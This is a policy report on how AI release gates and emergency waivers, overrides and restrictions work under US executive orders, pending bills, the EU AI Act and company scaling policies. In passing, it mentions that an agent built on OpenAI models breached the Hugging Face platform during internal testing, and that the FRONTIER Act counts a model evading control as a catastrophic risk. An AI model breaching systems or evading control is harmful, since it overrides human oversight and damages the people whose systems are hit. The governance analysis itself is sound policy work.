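# Designing AI release gates that stay binding during declared emergencies

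## What is a release gate, and how do emergencies defeat one?

An AI release gate is a review that a powerful AI model must pass before its developer deploys it. The reviewer may be a government agency, an outside body or a committee inside the company, but it must be able to delay or refuse the release. A safety test that is reported but cannot hold up the launch is useful, but it is not a gate. Gates usually apply only to covered models, meaning models capable enough, by a stated test, to fall under the rule. That test may be the amount of computation used in training, or a measured ability such as finding and exploiting software flaws.

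Governments have long used gates of this kind for new medicines, nuclear reactors and building projects that threaten rare species, and in each field they have had to decide what happens to the gate in a crisis. Review takes time, and in a war, an epidemic or a cyberattack, people who want a release can point to harm that is happening now, while the reviewer can point only to harm that might follow. The problem is harder with AI because the model under review may be the tool officials want for the emergency, and because a rival country's progress can be presented as an emergency. A gate that allows no exceptions will lose political support at the first crisis, but if any official can relax it by declaring an emergency, it offers little protection when a bad release would do the most damage.

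### Terms

A waiver is permission to release without meeting one of the gate's requirements. For example, an agency might let a developer skip the test of whether its model helps with biological weapons because the only qualified laboratory has a six-week queue. An override is a decision by a higher body to allow a release that the gate has refused or would refuse, as when a cabinet committee approves a model that the agency turned down. A waiver leaves no record of what the skipped test would have found, whereas an override of an actual refusal leaves a record that someone read the finding and allowed the release anyway.

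Emergency powers over AI can loosen or tighten controls. A loosening power lets a model past the gate, for example by allowing a minister to authorise a power company to use an unreviewed model during a blackout. A tightening power restricts or recalls a model. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic briefly had to disable its Fable 5 model in June 2026 after the US Commerce Department imposed export controls. Either power may depend on an emergency declaration, the formal act that activates authority unavailable in normal times. Safeguards that suit one power can be wrong for the other. A short expiry date limits a loosening power, but on a recall order it may allow a dangerous model back on the market.

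### Seven routes around the gate

Suppose a statute requires a 30-day government review of every covered model. A developer submits a model that is unusually good at finding flaws in industrial control software. On day 12, attackers black out parts of several regional power grids. The grid operators want the model that afternoon, but the reviewers have finished half their tests and do not yet know whether the model's safeguards would stop a hostile user from using the same skill to attack the grid.

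The most visible way around a gate is a formal waiver. The statute lets the energy secretary waive the remaining tests in the national interest, and the model is then legally released on day 13. The waiver at least leaves a signature, a date and a reason that a court or legislature can examine afterwards. *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026) proposes a public log of cases where the American government excuses its own reviewers from reporting, and a similar log would suit test waivers.

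Exemption by scope may need no new decision. If the statute does not cover military or national-security use, the developer can give the model to the armed forces' cyber command, whose contractors start using it on the utilities' networks, while the gate still binds everyone else. The US government already has a separate national-security channel for AI. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026, NSPM-11, which directs security agencies to work with industry to make the most advanced models broadly available to their staff. The memorandum also requires systems to be reliable and controllable, so models in that channel may still be checked, but by the agencies that want to use them. Scope can also depend on how a model is released. According to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China*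 (2026), the White House left open models, which outsiders can download and run themselves, out of its review framework. If the grid statute had the same gap, the developer could publish the model for download and would then be unable to recall it.

The government might instead amend the rule. If the agency used an emergency procedure to cut the review period from 30 days to ten, the model, now on day 12, would already have completed it. Unlike a waiver for one model, the amendment would also apply to later models, so a model submitted after power is restored would get only ten days of review too.

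Officials can defeat a gate by redefining its terms without changing the text of the rule. New guidance might define "release" as access for the general public, so that supplying the model to four hundred utilities doesn't count. Or the agency might raise the capability threshold so that the rule no longer covers the model. If the threshold is secret, outsiders may never learn that it changed.

A president can also replace the reviewer. The head of the agency declines to sign before her staff finish the tests, so the president dismisses her, and an acting head signs on day 14. Pressure on a reviewer can build slowly too, even without an emergency. The small federal centre that tests AI models, called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation until recently, is part of the Commerce Department. The Associated Press reported in *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White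 House* that the centre had no permanent leader. The government had hired a director in April and fired him within days, and his replacement resigned after a few months. The centre had stopped publishing its research, and two former officials said its staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Some observers think that closeness to the president could bring the centre more prominence and money. The report describes a fear that findings could be altered, but no case in which this happened. Still, a reviewer in that position would have little protection if a president wanted a particular answer within days.

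A review deadline can expire without anyone acting in bad faith. The agency lends its cyber specialists to the grid response, nobody runs the remaining tests, and day 30 arrives. The default rule, which covers missed deadlines, then determines what happens to the model. De Mooy wants the American framework to default to release because she thinks a government that wants to hold a model longer should have to invoke a defined legal authority and state its basis. She would also limit the possible outcomes to "proceed", conditions, limited deployment, bounded delay and restriction, and require written reasons for each. She worries that a government could hold a model indefinitely, and a default of release works well against that. In the grid case, though, it means the model is released without the remaining tests because the attack kept the reviewers busy until the deadline passed. A default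 of no release avoids this but puts the pressure back on whoever can grant a waiver. A drafter has to choose between these risks in advance and decide whether the clock runs while the reviewers are away.

The last way to defeat a gate is to ignore it. The developer switches the model on for the grid operators on day 12 and tells the agency afterwards, and prosecutors decide not to charge a company that has just helped restore power. Whether a gate stays binding in this case depends on who can go to court, how fast, and whether the penalty exceeds what the company gains.

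Banning waivers achieves little if the same official can still raise the threshold or dismiss the reviewer, so a gate is about as hard to bypass as the easiest route its drafters left open.

### When a check has held

Many checks in past emergencies existed on paper, and some were also carried out. To compare them by a stricter standard, we can say that a check held if someone carried it out during the emergency, it could have ended in a refusal, and the people in charge followed the result.

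Three versions of the grid case show that a check can meet some of the conditions without meeting the others. In the first, the energy secretary promises the model on television and the tests run that evening, so the check takes place but cannot end in a refusal. In the second, the reviewers squeeze the remaining tests into four days and reach a real verdict, that the safeguards fail, but a cabinet committee releases the model anyway. The check holds only in the third, where the reviewers refuse after the same four days and the government keeps the model back until the developer repairs the safeguards.

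The second condition is the hardest for outsiders to establish, because an approval looks the same whether the reviewer examined the model seriously or would have approved anything. Evidence for it includes a legal power to refuse, criteria fixed before the crisis, and refusals in comparable cases. The best evidence is a refusal that stood under pressure. A gate can also hold when the reviewer's decision is wrong. For example, a reviewer could keep a harmless and useful model from grid operators for a month, harming people who are without electricity.

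### The American review in late 2026

The United States has a review that resembles a gate in some ways but has no stated legal power to block a release. President Donald Trump created it on 2 June 2026 through Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). The order gave agencies 60 days to design a voluntary framework through which developers can give the government access to a "covered frontier model" for up to 30 days before they release it to "other trusted partners". The director of the National Security Agency sets the threshold for coverage, using a classified benchmark of cyber ability. Under the order's own terms, its provisions on model review do not authorize mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits.

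The 30 days are therefore counted before release to selected partners, and public release usually comes later. The law firm Fenwick notes in *What the New AI Executive Order Means for Businesses That Use AI* that the delay to the open market can exceed 30 days, and that the original proposal was for 90.

OpenAI's GPT-5.6 went through an improvised form of this review before the framework existed. In late June two White House offices, one for cyber policy and one for science and technology, asked the company to limit the model at first to a small set of government-approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) described this as the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch. OpenAI complied on 26 June, but its announcement, *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), objected that such a process should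 not become the "long-term default" because it keeps the best tools from users, including cyber defenders. The Commerce Department's testing centre ran further tests while OpenAI's technical experts stayed in Washington to answer questions. Fortune reported that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, described a "collaborative back and forth" with the commerce and treasury secretaries. OpenAI released the model generally on 9 July.

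*Scoop* (2026) reports that a source told Axios the administration had given the release a "green light". A White House official replied that "no such permission is required or granted" and that the companies alone decide timing and scope. Nobody had declared an emergency, so the episode is only a practice case for the three-part test, and it fits awkwardly. The centre ran its tests and OpenAI waited until the government was satisfied, but the government's legal power to refuse differed from its practical power.

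The dispute over "de facto licensing" is about the gap between those answers. On the left, the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the administration's steps together created a licensing regime, though no single step did, and that the export controls on Anthropic served as an implicit threat to every other developer. On the right, the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) called the programme a "de facto involuntary licensing/preapproval regime" whose requirements nobody knew, including the administration. Saif Khan, who advised the Biden administration on technology, called it an "opaque, almost vibes-based system", in remarks to Politico that PYMNTS relayed. The text of the order and a point of law count against the critics. Just Security explains that a mandatory permit needs a statute,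 that the order invokes no existing one, and that courts would quickly stop a permit scheme without one. Both sides can be right, since a company may follow a request that no court would enforce. The critics have two strong cases from a single month, but they lack one in which a developer declined the review and launched anyway, which would settle the matter by showing whether the developer suffered for it.

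Secrecy makes the dispute hard to resolve. The White House says it finalised the framework on 1 August, but it has not published the text. Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, sued on 1 September for the framework, the names of the participating companies and the legal authority behind it (*Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*, 2026). The government handed over 132 pages, which revealed very little, according to *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026). It declined to produce key documents despite an agreement struck in September, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. A coalition of left and right wants the text published, partly because open-source developers mostly did not get the preview that large companies got (Stan, 2026, *A secret AI review framework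 is an incumbent advantage*). In mid-October, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Conner, 2026) said it was still unclear which models the framework covers. Most of these complaints concern models the government might hold back unfairly. Secrecy does equal harm in the other direction, because people who do not know the standard cannot tell when officials have lowered it for an emergency.

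### Why the same executive can lift it

An executive order is a president's instruction to federal agencies, and a president can withdraw it with another order. President Joe Biden's main AI order, Executive Order 14110 of October 2023, set some similar tasks. Trump rescinded it on 20 January 2025, as the Congressional Research Service notes, and needed no vote from Congress.

Officials could relax the present review without revoking Order 14409. Participation is voluntary and 30 days is a maximum, so they could finish the review in an afternoon or tell a developer to skip it. The order creates no right that anyone can enforce against the government, so outsiders would have no claim under it if the review did not happen. In the grid case, the official who had asked the company to wait would not need any of the seven routes and would just call again to ask it to go ahead. Under De Mooy's distinction,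 the American review is still a "reservation of discretion", which rests on relationships and often on politics, and not a governance process, which has published thresholds, bounded timelines and accountability.

Discretion was useful when the White House wanted to narrow the launch of GPT-5.6, because it could do so by request when no statute covered the subject and few people knew what the model could do. But discretion is a poor basis for a gate that must bind in an emergency, since it belongs to the same people the gate has to bind. The Congressional Research Service lists other gaps in the voluntary design: major developers may decline to take part, officials may draw the criteria for coverage too narrowly, and the review may be too short to find the danger.

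A separate voluntary accord between the White House and six companies does not fill these gaps. On 3 December the parties agreed on outside auditors by the end of 2026 and on minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). None of the announced milestones gives an outsider the power to stop a release.

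A statute could limit the president's discretion, and the November elections made one more likely. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats will control both chambers from January, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. Representative Lori Trahan is reworking the FRONTIER Act, a bill on advanced AI, to expand incident reporting and to add disclosure and audit duties for AI systems that help build new models. Her Republican co-author has not signed on to the changes. The Leadership Now Project, a business group, wants the government to be able to stop the deployment of catastrophically risky models, which would be a tightening power. The Center for American Progress would give the president a temporary power to restrict models, subject to disclosure, court review and perhaps a congressional override. Any such law would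 still need the president's signature or a two-thirds vote in both chambers to override a veto. In a full Congress, an override takes 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate, up to 31 and 11 more than the Democrats will have.

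## What do today's AI rules say about emergencies?

The current American review needs no emergency clause, because officials can relax it at any time. Several other AI rules provide for emergencies. Some are in force, some are bills before Congress, and some are AI companies' own policies. They differ in who can use the emergency power, what it suspends, how long it lasts and who reviews its use.

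### The European Union's AI Act

The European Union's AI Act (2024) includes a procedure for putting an AI system into use before its provider has finished the required checks. The Act classes some systems as high-risk because of their uses, such as hiring staff or controlling an electricity supply. Before selling a high-risk system, the provider must complete a conformity assessment, a documented check that the system meets the Act's requirements on matters such as accuracy, human oversight and cybersecurity. Providers carry out many of these assessments themselves.

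Article 46 of the EU AI Act allows a national market surveillance authority, the regulator that polices products on sale, to authorise a specific high-risk system before its conformity assessment is complete. The reasons must be exceptional and concern public security, life and health, the environment, or key industrial and infrastructural assets. No government has to declare an emergency first. The authorisation applies in one country for a limited period, whose length the Act does not specify, while the provider completes the assessment. The regulator must still conclude that the system meets the Act's substantive requirements. The European Commission and the other member states then have 15 days to object. If any of them objects, the Commission decides whether the authorisation can stand.

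In an urgent case involving public security or an imminent threat to life, police and civil protection authorities can start using the system and request authorisation during or after its use. If the regulator refuses, they must stop at once and discard all the results. The electricity company in the grid case could not do this itself and would have to get the regulator's authorisation first.

Article 5 has a stricter version of the same idea. It bans most police use of live facial recognition and similar technology in public places, with exceptions for purposes such as finding kidnap victims or preventing a terrorist attack. Police still need prior authorisation from a court or an independent administrative authority for these exceptions. In an urgent case they may start without it, but they must request it within 24 hours, and if it is refused they must stop and delete the data. The deadline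 in Article 46 is only "without undue delay", which is easier to dispute.

Article 2(3) of the EU AI Act excludes systems supplied or used exclusively for military, defence or national-security purposes. A defence ministry needs no waiver to use an unassessed system for these purposes, and no EU regulator reviews its choice. The exclusion ends if the system is also used for civilian work. An army's cyber unit could use an unassessed tool on its own networks, but a utility that borrowed the tool to run a civilian grid would come under the Act.

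Article 46 of the AI Act applies to high-risk systems. A separate chapter covers general-purpose models, the broadly capable models on which developers build such systems. Developers of the most powerful models must evaluate them, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. They do not need an official's approval before release, so there is no approval for Article 46 to suspend when a company launches a new frontier model. Article 46 becomes relevant if someone builds that model into a high-risk system, such as a controller for an electricity supply. Article 93 lets the Commission ask a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model.

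### Waivers inside the US government

Two American rules let officials skip checks on AI that the government uses. The first, Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, covers autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without further human action. The January 2023 edition requires senior officials to review certain autonomous weapons before development and again before the armed forces field them. The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review for urgent military need, but cannot waive the legal review. This makes the legal review a core check as this report uses the term, meaning one that officials may not skip however little time they have.

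The Pentagon's main directive on autonomous weapons lets the department decide for itself whether a case is urgent, with no outside reviewer and no expiry date for a waiver. The directive may have changed, since *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026) reports that NSPM-11, the June memorandum on AI in national security, ordered the Pentagon to update it within 90 days.

The second rule, memorandum M-25-21 from the White House Office of Management and Budget (2025), covers civilian agencies. An agency that uses AI for decisions with serious effects on people must follow minimum practices, including testing before deployment and human oversight. The agency's chief AI officer can waive a practice for a particular use after finding in writing that following it would increase overall risk or seriously obstruct critical operations. The second ground could easily cover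 an emergency, but a waiver does not require one. The officer must track each waiver and report it to the budget office, which is also part of the executive branch. No court or legislature has to approve the waiver.

Both rules cover the government's own use of AI. They don't give anyone the power to exempt a company from a check before it releases a model to the public.

### The FRONTIER Act's emergency orders

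Several bills in Congress would give officials legal power over dangerous models. Section 8 of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) sets out an unusually detailed emergency procedure. It would let the secretary of commerce suspend or restrict the development, deployment or internal use of a frontier model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". The bill defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that the model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must involve the model helping with certain weapons, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control.

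Suppose the secretary serves a provisional order on a developer on 1 March. Normally the developer must first get notice, a hearing and a chance to fix the problem, but the secretary can skip these steps by explaining in writing why the danger is too close to wait. The order takes effect immediately. The developer has until 11 March to request an expedited hearing, and the secretary must decide within 30 days of receiving the request, by 10 April at the latest. At the hearing, the secretary must disclose the information behind the order and show that adequate evidence supports it. However, the secretary may choose a hearing officer to preside, so the first review stays inside the department that issued the order.

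The provisional order expires on 15 April, after 45 days, or seven days after the hearing decision if that comes sooner. To keep the restriction, the secretary must issue a final order, with a written finding that the danger exists, while the provisional order is still in force. A final order lasts 90 days. The secretary can renew it for up to 90 days at a time, but each renewal needs a new finding based on the facts at that point. The secretary cannot restart the 45 days with a second provisional order against the same activity unless the facts are materially different.

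Before a final order is issued, courts can hear only constitutional claims. Afterwards, the developer can sue in the federal district court in Washington, D.C., which can overturn the order if it is arbitrary or unlawful. The order stays in force during the lawsuit unless the judge decides otherwise. Congress receives a copy of every order within three days. Breaking an order can cost $10 million a day, and a wilful violation can bring up to ten years in prison.

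These limits are much tighter than those on the American waivers described above. But section 8 restricts models that officials already consider dangerous, so it does not create a release gate. Ordinarily, according to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary*, a developer publishes a transparency report before or at deployment. The largest developers must also hire a licensed independent assessor, who has 72 hours to alert the secretary after finding an imminent catastrophic risk.

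### Other bills before Congress

The American AI Security Act, which Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced on 10 November 2026, would create a release gate. Developers would have to give the National Security Agency access to covered models before a first release or a substantial modification. MeriTalk reports that the agency would have 30 days to look for capabilities that could enable serious cyberattacks or help with chemical, biological or radiological weapons. It could extend the review once, by another 30 days, according to New Jersey 101.5's *NJ congressman wants AI safety checks before powerful models go public*. Developers would generally have to follow the agency's recommendations to deploy a model, but they could deploy it anyway if the government missed its deadline.

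The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would let the government tighten control over AI systems after something has gone wrong. It would require companies to keep the technical ability to shut down their most powerful systems. The Department of Homeland Security could order a slowdown or shutdown after an incident such as a loss of control, or after unintended conduct by a system that caused at least ten deaths or $100 million in damage, according to TechRepublic's *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI*. The homeland security secretary would first consult the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence, according to the Office of Rep. Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026). Ignoring an emergency order could cost a company $20 million a day.

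The bill's harm thresholds are much lower than the FRONTIER Act's, but its coverage has gaps. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) notes that the bill covers systems offered to third parties and incidents outside structured testing. Two days before the sponsors introduced it, OpenAI disclosed that an agent built on its models had breached Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The breach began in an internal test with an unreleased model, so the bill might not cover the incident that prompted it.

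Anthropic has circulated its own draft bill, which would require the government to ask a judge before stopping a model. The company confirmed this on 16 October 2026, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic proposes law regulating AI to US lawmakers*. The harm thresholds match those in the FRONTIER Act. Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill*, citing Politico, which obtained the text, reports that the Commerce Department would have to apply to the federal district court in Washington to suspend a model. No other federal agency or officer could halt a model independently. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* quotes Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, who called the proposal "pretty reasonable" but "weaker" than the FRONTIER Act.

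In September, Republican senators John Thune and Ted Cruz were negotiating a draft AI bill with Democrat Amy Klobuchar. The bill would let the government block the release of certain models it judged unsafe, and the company could then challenge the decision in federal court, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). The negotiators had not published a text or settled how much power the government would have.

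The order of these steps matters most when there are only hours to act. Under Anthropic's draft, a dangerous model stays in use until a judge acts, while under the FRONTIER Act, a harmless model can stay off the market for weeks before a court may examine the evidence. Both use courts to protect developers from wrongful restrictions, but neither gives a judge a role when officials decide not to restrict a dangerous model.

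### How the bills treat loosening

Most of these proposals give much more detail on how officials may restrict a model than on how they may allow one to be released early. Section 8 of the FRONTIER Act takes up about 16 of the bill's 74 pages and contains no procedure for releasing an unassessed model in a crisis. Trahan's summary lists no such power elsewhere in the bill. This may be because the bill doesn't require approval before release, so there is no approval to waive. That reason doesn't apply to the American AI Security Act, which does create a gate. MeriTalk describes only one way a model can be released under that act before its review is finished, which is if the review's deadline passes.

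Recent events may also explain the emphasis on limiting restrictions. Lau and colleagues recount that after the June export controls on Anthropic, members of Congress from both parties demanded to know the legal basis, and a legal technology firm sued. The Commerce Department withdrew the controls at the end of the month but reserved the right to reconsider. A developer that loses sales to such an order has a strong interest in limiting the power behind it, whereas the people a hasty release might harm are harder to identify in advance and few of them will lobby Congress.

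Even without a waiver clause, the FRONTIER Act's requirements could loosen in an emergency. Independent assessors must judge whether a developer's safeguards are good enough, and safeguards pass when the model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. During a blackout, the expected benefits of a model that can restore power rise sharply. An assessor could then accept safeguards that would have failed a week earlier, without any official's sign-off. The test for an emergency order does not weigh benefits against risk.

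The commerce secretary could also lift an order. Section 8 lists the conditions under which the secretary must do so, for example when the danger has passed, but it does not expressly forbid lifting one sooner. To lift an order before it expires, the secretary must give written reasons and publish them with any necessary redactions. If the secretary lets the order expire, the bill requires only a notice to congressional committees within seven days, so the secretary could drop a restriction without publishing reasons by waiting.

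The secretary would appoint a new under secretary for AI security and would have to consult this official on these decisions, but would not need their agreement. An earlier proposal, the U.S. Senate's *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* (2024), would have put its pre-deployment reviews under an official nominated by the president and confirmed by the Senate, which would at least have given the reviewer a separate source of authority.

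The FRONTIER Act guards against one of the workarounds discussed earlier, changing the definition of a covered model. The under secretary can raise the computing threshold only through a regulation that takes effect at least 180 days after publication, which is too slow for a sudden crisis. But the Act's definition of catastrophic risk excludes lawful federal government activity. Like the EU's military exclusion, this removes much official use from the emergency procedure without anyone having to invoke an exception.

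### State laws

The three main state laws on frontier AI do not require developers to get official approval before launch, so they do not need a clause for suspending that requirement in an emergency. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act rely mainly on published safety information and incident reports. Illinois's SB 315 adds annual independent audits, which Mondaq's *AI* (2026) describes as the first state requirement of this kind.

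California requires faster reporting in an emergency. A developer normally has 15 days to report a critical safety incident, but only 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The report may help the authorities respond, but the clause gives them no new power to stop a model.

Federal legislation could displace parts of all three laws. The FRONTIER Act would bar new state obligations on transparency, audits and incident reporting, and Trahan's summary lists the three laws as targets. She issued a revised summary on 19 November under which, according to Broadband Breakfast, state laws that offer more protection would remain, but she had not published matching bill text.

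### Company policies

AI companies have written more openly than Congress about loosening AI restrictions in an emergency. Anthropic's first *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2023) promised to hold back more capable models until adequate safeguards were ready, but made an exception for extreme emergencies. Its example was an imminent global catastrophe, caused by a rogue state's reckless AI development, that AI could help stop. Anthropic said it might then loosen its restrictions substantially, in consultation with governments, and would present its case publicly as far as possible. The company would still have made the decision itself, and the policy set no end date for the exception.

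The October 2024 version of Anthropic's policy replaced that scenario with one that seems much more likely. If another developer reached, or was about to reach, a dangerous level of capability without equivalent safeguards, Anthropic might lower its own requirements, reasoning that its model would then add little to the total risk. It promised to acknowledge the overall danger and press the US government to regulate. Anthropic rewrote the policy again in 2026, as version 3.0.

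OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) also lets the company adjust its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the risks have changed and judge that the adjustment would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also commits to announcing the change and keeping its own safeguards more protective than the competitor's. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (February 2025 version) is less specific. It warns that Google's adoption of the safety measures may depend on whether other organisations adopt similar ones.

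The argument for these clauses is that one company's restraint achieves little if an equally dangerous model is already available elsewhere. This is a serious argument, but it makes a rival's behaviour grounds for an exception, and in a competitive industry such grounds may arise often. If one developer releases a model with weak safeguards, a second may cite it when relaxing its own, and a third can then cite both. None of the clauses sets a date for restoring the original safeguards or lets an outside body refuse the change.

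### Comparison

The table covers the American proposals as they stood in autumn 2026, before any had become law.

| Rule | Who decides | What the decision does | How long it lasts | Who reviews it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 46, regulator's authorisation | National market surveillance authority | Loosens: allows a high-risk system into use before its formal assessment is complete | A limited period, with no fixed number of days | European Commission, after an objection or on its own doubts |
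| EU AI Act, Article 46, urgent use | Police or civil protection authority | Loosens: allows use before authorisation | Until the regulator decides; after a refusal, use stops and users discard the results | National market surveillance authority |
| EU AI Act, Article 5, live biometric identification | Police | Loosens: allows use before authorisation | Police must request authorisation within 24 hours | Court or independent authority |
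| Directive 3000.09 (2023 edition) | Deputy secretary of defense | Loosens: waives senior review, but not legal review | No fixed limit | No outside reviewer |
| Memorandum M-25-21 | Agency's chief AI officer | Loosens: waives minimum practices for a particular use | No fixed limit | Budget office receives a report |
| FRONTIER Act, section 8 | Commerce secretary | Tightens: suspends or restricts a model | Up to 45 days, then 90 days, renewable | Department hearing, then federal court after a final order |
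| American AI Security Act | National Security Agency | Gate: reviews a model before release | 30 days, extendable once by 30; release allowed if the government misses the deadline | Not described in press accounts |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Homeland security secretary | Tightens: slows or shuts down a system after an incident | Not described in press accounts | Not described in press accounts |
| Anthropic's draft bill | Federal judge, at the Commerce Department's request | Tightens: suspends a model | Not described in press accounts | The judge, before the suspension |
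| Senate draft | Federal government | Tightens: blocks release of a model | Not settled publicly | Federal court, if the company sues |
| Anthropic (2023 and 2024), OpenAI (2025) and Google (2025) policies | The company | Loosens: relaxes its own safeguards | No fixed limit | No outside body with power to refuse |

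## Who may declare the emergency that relaxes the gate?

Many of the exceptions described above let one party decide alone. For example, the deputy secretary of defense decides for autonomous weapons, and an AI company decides for its own models.

### Four roles

Relaxing a gate in an emergency involves four roles: reporting the facts, declaring that they amount to an emergency, deciding whether to relax the gate, and benefiting from the release. In the grid case, the electricity companies and the government's cyber agency report which substations are down and how the attackers got in. The president declares the emergency, and the energy secretary decides whether to waive the remaining tests. The developer benefits by gaining several hundred customers, and politicians benefit if voters will judge them by how soon the power returns.

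Whether an emergency exists is a separate question from whether the gate should be relaxed. A blackout can be a real emergency even if releasing the model would do nothing to end it, or would help the attackers more than the defenders. An official who decides both questions can easily assume that any emergency justifies relaxing the gate. Under American drug law, the health secretary declares the emergency and the drug regulator then decides on each product. Under American endangered species law, however, a national security finding by the defence secretary is enough for an exemption.

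If the official who declares the emergency also supervises the people reporting the facts, those people soon learn which facts the official wants to hear. A company that reports the danger and profits from the release has a reason to exaggerate the danger, and there may be no time to check its report. Separating these roles adds some delay at each handover, and it achieves little if a president can dismiss everyone involved.

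### The candidates

The table compares six possible declarers, assuming that the emergency would loosen the gate.

| Candidate | Speed | Knowledge | Interest in the release | Accountability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| President | Hours | Broad, but depends on briefings | Strong: wants the crisis to end, and may favour or dislike the developer | Elections, Congress, courts |
| Minister or agency head | Hours | Good within one field | Strong if the agency is responsible for the response | The president, legislative hearings, courts |
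| Legislature | Usually days or longer; a committee can be faster | Limited without expert briefings | Mixed, because it includes the opposition | Elections and recorded votes |
| Court | Hours for a temporary order, months for a full ruling | Depends on the evidence the parties bring | Usually none | Written reasons and appeals |
| Independent technical body | Days, or hours if it has already tested the model | Best on the model, weak on war and diplomacy | Low if the law protects its funding and leaders | Published findings, but no voters |
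| Developer | Immediate | Best on its own model | Strongest | Investors, customers and legal penalties |

None of the six is good on every count, which is a reason to divide the work among them. A president or minister can judge whether the country faces an emergency, and a technical body can judge whether the model would help and what it might break. Writing about restrictions on AI, Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, similarly treats creating an evaluator and creating the authority to act on its findings as separate problems. A government with an evaluator but no legal power to act on its findings resorts to unsuitable emergency tools, and officials with power but no credible evaluator act on claims that nobody has checked.

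### The National Emergencies Act

In the United States, the president usually declares emergencies under the National Emergencies Act of 1976. The Act does not define an emergency, and the president does not need Congress's consent to declare one. The declaration activates powers that other statutes grant for national emergencies, and the president must name the provisions he intends to use.

Whether declaring a national emergency under the Act relaxes a release gate would therefore depend on the wording of the gate statute. If the statute never mentions national emergencies, a declaration would not allow a waiver. If it lets the energy secretary waive tests "during a national emergency", the condition may already be met on the day the law takes effect, because presidents renew old emergencies every year and dozens are in force at any time. A careful drafter would require a new declaration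 about the particular event.

Congress originally kept a strong check on these declarations, because both houses could end an emergency by a resolution that did not go to the president. In *INS v. Chadha* (1983), the Supreme Court considered a House of Representatives vote that had cancelled an official decision to let Jagdish Chadha, who had overstayed a student visa, remain in the country. The Court ruled that an act with this kind of legal effect must pass both houses and then go to the president for signature or veto. Congress could therefore no longer end an emergency without sending the resolution to the president.

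Congress amended the National Emergencies Act in 1985 to comply. To end an emergency against the president's wishes, Congress must now pass a joint resolution and, if the president vetoes it, override the veto with a two-thirds vote in each house. In 2019, both houses voted to end President Trump's emergency on the southern border. He vetoed the resolution, and the House failed to override him.

A gate statute could avoid this problem by having the exception expire unless Congress passes a law to continue it. The president would presumably sign that law, but could no longer use the veto to keep the exception in place against a majority in Congress.

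### What courts will examine

The Supreme Court's February 2026 ruling on emergency tariffs shows which parts of an emergency power judges are most willing to examine. The tariffs were based on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 (IEEPA). It lets a president regulate or prohibit many foreign transactions after declaring a national emergency over an "unusual and extraordinary threat" that comes largely from abroad. President Trump declared emergencies over illegal drugs and over trade deficits, and imposed tariffs in response to each.

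In *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (2026), six of the nine US Supreme Court justices found that the power to "regulate" imports under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) does not include a power to tax them. Chief Justice John Roberts called this the only question before the Court, according to CBS News. The justices did not decide whether the drug trade or the trade deficit was a real emergency. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, they did not analyse the conditions for using IEEPA, and they left its powers over embargoes, sanctions and frozen assets unchanged.

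Roberts also relied on the major questions doctrine, under which the executive needs clear permission from Congress to claim a power of great economic or political importance. He saw no exception for emergency statutes. Only two justices joined that part of his opinion, so it does not bind other courts. The Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Rules Against Tariffs Imposed Under the International Emergency Economic Powers* (2026) explains that the three other justices in the majority reached the same result through an ordinary reading of the statute.

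The ruling suggests that a release gate's limits on what an official may do are easier to enforce than its limits on what counts as an emergency. If the law allows only temporary access for electricity companies, a court can strike down a release to the general public without deciding how serious the blackout is. A law that allows "any necessary measure" gives the court far fewer grounds to block the release. But even a successful challenge can come too late. Trump announced the first of these tariffs on 1 February 2025, and the tariffs stayed in force for more than a year because the lower courts paused their own rulings against them.

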